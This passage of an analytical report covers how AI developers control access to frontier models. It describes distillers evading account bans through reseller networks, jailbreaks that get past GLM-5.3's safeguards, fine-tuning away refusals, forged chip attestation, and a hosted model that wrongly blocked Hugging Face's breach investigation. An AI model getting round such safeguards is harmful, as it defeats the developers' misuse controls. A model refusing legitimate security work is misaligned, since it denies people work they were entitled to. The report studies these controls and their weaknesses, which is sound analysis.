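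Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the resellers replaced it.

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Shevlane's suggestion of limiting how much each user can ask would therefore have done little unless Anthropic could tell that the accounts belonged together. It linked them through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts. Some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

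Only Anthropic and its partners can check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This supports part of Anthropic's account, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

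A model trained on Claude's answers acquires some of the skills those answers demonstrate. Thirteen million exchanges about coding could make it much better at programming without teaching it any virology. It doesn't receive Claude's weights, and Claude's classifiers stay on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Use controls can still limit which skills are copied. If Fable passes a hacking question to an older model, the distiller gets only the older model's answer.

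Anthropic argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges shows that the copying was extensive, but it doesn't measure how much the copying improved the companies' models. It is weak evidence that DeepSeek relied on American models, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. DeepSeek may still have benefited, since a small set of well-chosen answers can be useful in training.

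Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers used most, and it shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. Fable sends suspected distillation requests to an older model. Anthropic reported that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would have reduced the 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The lower figure is still about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A host can fix a jailbreak for all users, but closing a distiller's account doesn't recover the answers the distiller has already collected.

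### Stolen weights and customised copies

A thief who copies the weights gets everything that distillation leaves out. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, stealing the public version means stealing the restricted one. The classifiers, account checks and logs would stay on Anthropic's servers. The stolen model would keep the refusals it learned in training, but the thief could fine-tune them away. Running the model would require expensive hardware, which suggests that the most likely thieves are governments and large companies.

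The checks on customers don't prevent theft of the weights. The developer has to limit which employees and programs can read the weights, and monitor the data leaving its machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which could hold more than 100 million replies of a thousand words. Because the file is so large, a limit on outgoing data can slow a theft without affecting ordinary customers, though it doesn't stop an employee who can walk out with a disk.

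Hosted fine-tuning creates a smaller risk. A customer's training examples may weaken the model's refusals, sometimes even when each example looks harmless. The developer can screen the examples, test the adapted model before switching it on, and keep running the same classifiers around it. If something goes wrong, the developer can delete the adapted copy.

### What monitoring costs users

A host must store requests to look for patterns across them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic to its strongest models, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

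These promises limit who sees the data but don't remove the risk. A security team may send details of flaws it hasn't fixed yet, and a thief could steal whatever the host has stored, or a court could order the host to release it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". Applicants to the verification programmes may also have to submit a government ID, take a live selfie, and describe their work.

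A developer can monitor prompts and answers without storing them itself. Anthropic is testing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the automated checks while the data stays in the customer's own infrastructure. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the first users, and eligible customers can avoid the 30-day storage until they adopt the system. A small clinic or law firm that isn't eligible has to accept the storage or use a less capable model.

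## How soon do downloadable models catch up, and can they carry safeguards?

A host's controls can restrict access to an ability only until someone publishes an open-weight model that also has it. After that, a criminal whom Anthropic has banned can download that model and run it without an account. The open-weight lag is the time between an ability first appearing in a hosted model and first appearing in an open-weight one.

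Suppose a laboratory launches a model in January that can write working exploits, and gives the unrestricted version only to vetted defenders. If downloadable models lag six months behind, anyone can download an equivalent in July, or in April if the lag is three months. After that, the laboratory's controls protect only what its models have learned to do since January. In the game that Landolt and colleagues designed, the best head start for defenders with two flaws to repair was 24 weeks, which is slightly less than the six-month lag but nearly twice the three-month one.

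### Three months or seven?

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses a fixed index of benchmark scores to measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from the release of the first publicly available hosted model that scored at least as well to the release of the weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the hosted model it matched. Most models lagged by two to six months, including DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Amazon's Ergo (175 days).

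On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A hosted model had first reached 337 93 days earlier, which puts the lag at 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops, so the figure for the same model can be 64 days or 93 days depending on the date of measurement.

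The research group Epoch AI has found that downloadable models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports the average gap since January on an index that combines many benchmarks, and compares its size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cybersecurity as the leading hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

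Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks a model can complete at least half the time. It uses data from METR, a research nonprofit that defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind hosted ones. The hosted models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so when the best hosted model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight one can do a task of about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted. But the report's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

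The UK's AI Security Institute reported its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

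The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models' abilities but did not estimate the gap in months. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
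| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General benchmark scores | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking benchmark scores | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different subjects and dates and count different hosted models. Raschka leaves out models that the public can't use, and so doesn't measure the lag from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. An estimate of how long controls keep an ability scarce should measure from that limited release.

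GLM-5.3 is the best test case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But Nathan Lambert, who generally defends open models, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 163 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, so the lag for this ability was at most about five and a half months.

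### Benchmark scores and useful work

Developers know which public benchmarks buyers look at and can tune their models to do well on them. The questions may also end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

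Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows the same pattern. It scored close to the leading hosted models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it was far behind them in mathematics and in a UK test of hacking ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall and would do worse in practice than its scores suggested.

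How far Kimi K3 lagged also depends on the task. According to Mozilla, it came first in a blind comparison of website code. In professional work that experts graded, Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 Elo points. If those points work as they do in chess, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Many businesses could accept that gap, especially at a lower price.

The gap between downloadable models and the leading hosted ones is wider on long attacks than on short ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into simulated company networks. A hosted OpenAI model with restricted access achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI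 model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

Even a short lag can matter a great deal, because one generation of models may succeed where the last one failed, as GPT-6 Astra did against the institute's Zero Energy network. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Yaroslavvb reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, 3.4 months after a hosted model had reached that score. By then, the best hosted model had reached 60. The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller gap in scores, because the pace of progress can change.

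Attackers also need more than a capable model. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. By October 30, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a website carrying the exploit, which is a real obstacle, though criminals have plenty of experience with it.

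### The price falls during the wait

An ability usually costs less to use by the time it reaches an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the price would fall about 1.9-fold in three months and 3.6-fold in six.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

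| Source | Fall in a year | In three months | In six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 13-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.5- to 1.8-fold | 2.2- to 3.2-fold |
| Mozilla, GPT-4 level only | About 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

Based on Epoch AI's figure, an attack that costs $1,000 in model fees when models can first carry it out would cost about $280 six months later. Prices don't always fall steadily. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

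Open-weight models are often cheaper than hosted models of similar ability. At the developers' prices, one of the British institute's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker can make up for some failures with more attempts. Hosted models get cheaper too. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

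Lower prices also help defenders, who can scan more of their own code for the same money. The benefit is smaller for a volunteer who already has more bug reports than they have time to address.

### Who can run a very large model

The best open-weight models are too big for most people to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even at low precision. A computer has to hold most or all of that in fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. Tom's Hardware reported that the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, say it needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and more for a busy service. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips.

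Users with less hardware have to run smaller models, which lag further behind. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model was three points below the best hosted one. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server was ten points below, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 below. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

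These costs are a serious obstacle for a small clinic that wants to keep patient records in the building. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, high infrastructure costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. Such costs hardly limit a government or a large company. A criminal group is somewhere in between, because it can rent chips for a few days or pay by the token for a model that someone else hosts.

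Renting restores a little control. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can keep records and close accounts, and a company that rents out chips at least knows who paid. But the attacker can choose the least careful provider in the world, and with rented chips the provider may never see the prompts. Hardware requirements therefore delay private users with small budgets more than they delay the attackers who could do the most damage.

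### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so American chip controls could lengthen the lag. Chinese laboratories can use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely.

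Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot's models arrive three months behind the frontier and it publishes one every six months, the lag grows from three months on release day to nine just before the next release, an average of six. With a year between releases, it grows from three months to 15, an average of nine.

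That example assumes nobody else publishes a better model in between, which is unlikely while DeepSeek and Z.ai are publishing such models. But the same rule could also slow those companies, and with less computing power their models might arrive further behind. The rule can't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

Effective measures against distillation could have a similar effect. US security agencies alleged in September that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown". Thezvi thought distillation clearly explained part of Kimi K3's ability, but nowhere near all of it, since the model was also unusually large. If that is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag but not make it permanent.

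The lag would also grow if the leading Chinese firms stopped publishing weights, for instance to earn more from hosting. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was almost six months behind when it came out, roughly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was that week. The short lag depends on the decisions of a few companies, so anyone who relies on open weights can't count on it lasting.

Downloadable models could catch up sooner if a leading laboratory published one of its best models, or if a thief leaked one. Training methods that need less computing power would help developers with fewer chips. The gap could also narrow if developers of hosted models slowed down, voluntarily or because a government made them wait, while open-weight developers carried on.

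Trend lines are a poor guide to which of these will win. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for hosted models. Open-weight models therefore gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). They start 0.8 of a doubling behind, so they would draw level in about 11 months if both trends held. But Dborin, in *Prediction*, looked at a similar narrowing gap and forecast an open-weight model at the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

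### Locks on a local copy

A short lag would matter less if downloadable models could carry effective safeguards, but those on the leading ones work poorly. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The British institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

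Shevlane listed methods from 2018 to 2021 for controlling a model that runs on the user's own computer. One was obfuscation, in which the developer releases only a smaller, simpler model distilled from the original. This copy hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune. Another method, MimosaNet, adds weights that have no effect unless someone changes them, which ruins the model's performance. A developer can also encrypt the weights, and could issue time-limited keys so that it can withdraw access later.

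Shevlane described how these methods work but gave no evidence that they would hold against a determined attacker with a large language model. The methods also mostly protect the developer's property. Obfuscation doesn't stop anyone from using the smaller model for harm, and a customer with a valid key can misuse an encrypted model as easily as any other. None of the methods has become a standard part of publishing weights, and encryption could hardly become one, because a model that needs the developer's key is no longer open to everyone.

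### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Later researchers tried to make a model safe even when its user has full control of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, on the theory that users can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the knowledge in place.

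The researchers first searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed this check. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. In the gentler version, a small AI classifier checked the rest during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text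 that had been filtered out, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps.

This is the most encouraging result for downloadable models, but it covers a narrow case. The largest attack tested used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and a government could use far more. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the test models, and a model of that size might infer some of what the filter removed.

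Filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. That weakness matters more now that people use models as agents that look things up themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that "circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped against this. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

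Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out certain research on viruses and still have a good programming assistant. But much of the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw in code is also needed to repair one, so there may be little a developer could remove without making the model less useful to defenders.

### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also leave the knowledge in and try to make the refusals permanent. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how readily the copy complies with harmful requests, and adjusts the original so that future copies will keep refusing. The developer also trains the original on ordinary requests so that it remains useful.

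SEAM, a method from 2025, aims to make a model get worse at other tasks when someone fine-tunes it for harmful ones. During fine-tuning, each example pushes the model's weights in some direction. SEAM measures the angle between the push from harmful examples and the push from ordinary ones, and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions.

Both methods have turned out weaker than they first appeared. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker may not even need to fine-tune the model. Protected models had mostly answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests, but simple, well-known techniques raised that share to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better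 than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues proposed an improved training method, but it cut attackers' success by only 10% to 20%.

Defences are hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Without common tests, a developer can honestly report that its model resisted every attack it tried and still release a model that is vulnerable to a different attack.

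### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses the chip, rather than the model itself, to enforce restrictions. Some processors can set aside a protected area and encrypt its contents in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read them. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software running there, a process called attestation. A developer could send a hospital encrypted weights, check this statement, and release the key only if the protected area contains the approved model and its filters. The hospital could then use the model without sending its records off-site or seeing the weights.

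This is structured access on the customer's own hardware, and it answers the privacy objection better than ordinary hosting does. It restores only some of the developer's control. Filters can run beside the model, but the developer won't see patterns of misuse across customers unless the machine reports them, which would give up some of the privacy. The developer can stop issuing keys, but a machine that already has one may keep working until it restarts or the key expires. The method also doesn't help small organisations that can't afford the chips it requires.

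Its main weakness is that the customer has the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted keys that let them forge attestation statements, including for systems that use Nvidia's protected chips. A forged statement could persuade a developer to send its key to an unprotected machine, where the customer could copy the weights. A developer might reasonably trust a hospital or an established cloud company not to try this, but would be unwise to rely on the chip alone against a foreign intelligence service, which could keep the server in its own laboratory indefinitely.

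## What developers gain from selling access, publishing or withholding

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over them, and technical locks on local copies don't reliably restore it. Publishing also lets any company with enough chips sell the same model. A developer that hosts the model keeps both control and customers, so hosting might seem the best choice whether a developer cares only about money or only about safety.

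For the leading American laboratories, selling access has mostly served both commercial and safety goals. A host can charge for every token, hide its methods from competitors, and cut off customers who abuse the service. The same measures often serve both goals. A host can use the secret key it issues for billing to trace and ban a customer, and guarding the weights protects revenue while making it harder for users to remove the model's refusals.

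### Where safety and profit part

Safety checks drive customers away from a host. If the host keeps sending a biologist's questions to an older model, the biologist has less reason to pay for the new one. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model after a hosted model blocked its investigation of a break-in at the company, so the check turned away a legitimate user without catching a criminal.

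A laboratory that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it, and it loses revenue because it can't sell the model to the public while competitors catch up. Landolt and colleagues included this loss as a weekly delay cost in their game.

A host that drops its checks can win customers frustrated by other hosts' checks and sell to everyone still waiting for a withheld model. If every host ran the same checks, frustrated customers would have nowhere better to go. This is an inference from incentives, because hosts don't publish how many customers their filters drive away. Commercial pressure or better filters could explain why Anthropic cut blocked requests between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

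### When publishing pays

A profit-seeking firm publishes a model when doing so raises profit from its other products by more than it reduces profit from selling access. Those products might include cloud computing, chips, advertising or later versions of the model.

Suppose two firms have equally good models (the numbers here are invented). Each sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $5 per million and spends $2 per million on running the model, so each earns $300 million a year. If either firm publishes its weights, other hosts take 60% of its sales, which costs it $180 million a year.

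The first firm sells only access, and publishing would bring it $30 million a year through publicity and support contracts. The second also rents out computing power, and would earn $120 million from the extra computing power that developers would rent after trying its free model. Neither firm should publish.

Then a price war cuts the access price to $3. Each firm now earns $1 per million tokens instead of $3, so publishing would cost it only $60 million. The cloud firm now publishes, while the access-only firm still keeps its model hosted.

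| Access price per million tokens | Access profit lost by publishing | Access-only firm gains | Cloud firm gains | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $180 million | $30 million | $120 million | Neither |
| $3.00 | $60 million | $30 million | $120 million | The cloud firm |
| $2.40 | $24 million | $30 million | $120 million | Both |

A licence can change the result. Suppose the access-only firm publishes its weights but requires other hosts to pay it 30% of their revenue from the model. At $3 per million tokens, those hosts sell 60 trillion tokens for $180 million and owe the firm $54 million. With the $30 million from publicity and support, the firm gains $84 million, which is more than the $60 million it loses by publishing, so it should publish the weights as well as sell access. At $5 per million tokens, it should still only sell access.

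A shortage of chips can also reduce the revenue a developer loses by publishing its model. If customers want 100 trillion tokens a year and a firm selling only access can serve just 40 trillion, it loses nothing by letting other hosts sell the other 60 trillion, as long as its own customers stay and the price holds.

The example may overstate the cloud firm's gain from publishing, because any cloud company can run published weights and some of the extra spending may go to competitors. Other hosts may also push the access price down, which would make publishing more expensive for both firms.

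### What a firm can protect, and what its rivals learn

How much a firm loses by publishing a model's weights depends on what competitors can do with them. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) examined this using the history of earlier technologies and a framework from the economist David Teece. Teece argued in 1986 that an innovator's profits depend on its control over the knowledge behind the innovation and over the other assets needed to sell it.

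They thought patents protected AI models poorly, and that secrecy and know-how that is hard to teach worked better, at least for a time. As an example of secrecy failing, they gave Meta's Llama, whose weights leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from Llama.

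Customers still flocked to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the leak. Azoulay and colleagues attributed the strength of large firms mainly to six other assets: computing power, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and feedback from users. They predicted that a few large firms would dominate, and suggested that the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that published its models to strengthen its other businesses, attract talent and weaken its competitors. Their argument rests on precedent and doesn't estimate what any firm gains, but it suggests that a giant with its own data centres has less to lose from publishing than a start-up whose only asset is its model.

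Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, used a mathematical game to study what rivals learn. In the first period, a developer sells its model to a business customer, which adapts it for its own product. A rival developer arrives in the second period. The more open the first model is, the cheaper it is to adapt, so the customer puts more work into it, but the rival also learns more from it. The customer's experience with the first model makes switching less attractive, an effect Xu and colleagues call a "data flywheel".

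Both developers charge the same low price in the second period, and their condition for the customer to stay simplifies to:

k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

Here k is the strength of the flywheel. The developer has three strategies. In "Harvest", it charges a high price, opens the model fully and gives up the second period. In "Defend", it charges the high price but limits openness just enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate", it charges a low price to encourage use, which lets it be more open and still keep the customer. The table uses the paper's formulas and the values from one of its charts, where openness can't exceed 1.5.

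| Flywheel strength (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

Openness therefore falls sharply and then recovers as the developer's advantage grows. This leads to what Xu and colleagues call the "openness trap". In the last row, a law requiring full openness would raise openness from 1.29 to 1.50. The developer would then lose its customer in the second period, so it would go back to Harvest and charge five times as much in the first. They found that such a law leaves society worse off when the flywheel is strong.

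The game assumes that the two models are equally good and that the developer can change how open it is from one period to the next. Nobody can take back published weights, so the second assumption fits documentation and licences better than weights. Xu and colleagues named Meta as an example of Dominate and OpenAI as an example of Defend, but they didn't measure the flywheel for either company.

### Giving up money now for a better model later

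A firm may also publish a model because what others build with it helps the firm make its next one. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure this with data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 on six features, including its licence and training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month on Hugging Face.

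For a model of median quality, their estimates imply that raising openness by 0.1 increases adoption by nearly half, relative to the number of developers who choose none of these models. For the best model in the data, the same change reduces adoption by about a fifth. One possible reason is that few people have the hardware to run a very capable model, so they care less about being free to run it themselves.

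Jamison and Yu then compared successive generations of models. Having a hundred more developers build on one generation was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large effect, but the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of models, and firms that attract more developers may improve faster for other reasons.

Finally, they estimated what openness was worth to the firms. They assumed that each firm had chosen its openness to maximise profit, and worked out which costs and benefits would explain those choices. Immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so the firms must have expected later benefits to cover the rest. Alibaba was the only one of the four main owners with a clear short-run gain.

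The conclusion is plausible, but the estimate is fragile. Jamison and Yu calculated the costs, which nobody observed, by assuming that each adopter had a short-run value of 2.5, but their next step estimated that value at about 0.03. They report that repeating the two steps until the figures agreed didn't work reliably with their data. All 95 models had downloadable weights, so the study compares more and less open releases and can't directly explain why a firm publishes weights at all.

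### Legal exemptions for open models

The law can add to the gain from publishing. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence of one of Alibaba's smaller models mattered more under the act than its design did.

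If the exemption saved the access-only firm in the example $10 million a year, the firm would publish at any price below about $2.67 instead of $2.50, which is a small change. The strongest models don't qualify for the exemption. A licence that makes large hosts pay probably doesn't count as free and open-source, so a firm may have to choose between the exemption and a share of other hosts' revenue.

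### Firms with something else to sell

Nvidia fits the simple rule best. It makes its money from chips and has little revenue from model access to lose, and anyone who runs its open Nemotron models needs chips, very often Nvidia's. Amazon's Ergo also fits, since Amazon rents out computing power and can charge for running Ergo as it does for other companies' models. These explanations are inferences from what the two companies sell. Amazon may also have published Ergo because a model well behind the leaders would have earned little as a closed product.

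Meta sells advertising, and in 2024 it stated that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted by Jamison and Yu). Free models could still help it by spreading its technology and attracting researchers. But Meta's policy has varied. In 2022 it withheld the weights of its largest OPT language model from the public, probably because it feared misuse, according to Azoulay and colleagues. In early 2023 it gave out Llama only on request. After Llama leaked, Meta published its successors openly, and it later began offering Llama through its own API.

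The rule explains why Meta could afford to publish its models, but not the timing, because Meta was already an advertising company when it held its models back. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that Meta would stay open if openness conflicted with its other goals. An advertising company initially has no revenue from selling access to protect, but that changes as soon as it opens an API.

OpenAI sells access, so under the rule it should keep its best models hosted and publish only models that would take few sales from them. It did this with gpt-oss, which was weaker than its hosted o3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes the same division at Google, which offers open-weight models but reserves its most capable ones for controlled services. A weaker free model can bring in developers who later pay for the stronger one.

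### Moonshot and the shortage of chips

Moonshot looks like a counterexample because it depends on selling its models yet published its strongest one. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights on July 27.

Publishing a model's weights can help a developer that can't serve all its customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing them would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. Graham and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company chose to publish later generations.

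The K3 licence lets anyone download and modify the model, and lets businesses use it internally for free. A company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a year. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling access to models owes nothing, while a large cloud company that has only just begun to offer K3 needs an agreement at once.

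Moonshot has asked large customers for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 and was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides hadn't agreed on how to audit the number of tokens sold. DigitalOcean, a smaller American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement, as NDTV's *Alibaba To Charge Big Users Of Its Next Open-Source AI Model* reported.

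Moonshot's licence income was still small in August. Huxiu noted that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, earned about $7.7 million in 2025, below the $20 million threshold. Graham and Xu, writing about the American market, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform there exceeds it. Moonshot's licence revenue will therefore have to come mostly from large clouds, many of them American. That makes the revenue vulnerable to the US government, which could forbid licence agreements more easily than it could stop downloads.

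Publishing also seems to have lowered prices less than one might expect. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that several independent hosts charged about the same for K3 as Moonshot, which asks $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It had no evidence that Moonshot had set their prices. The hosts run K3 on their own chips, so Moonshot doesn't pay for that computing power.

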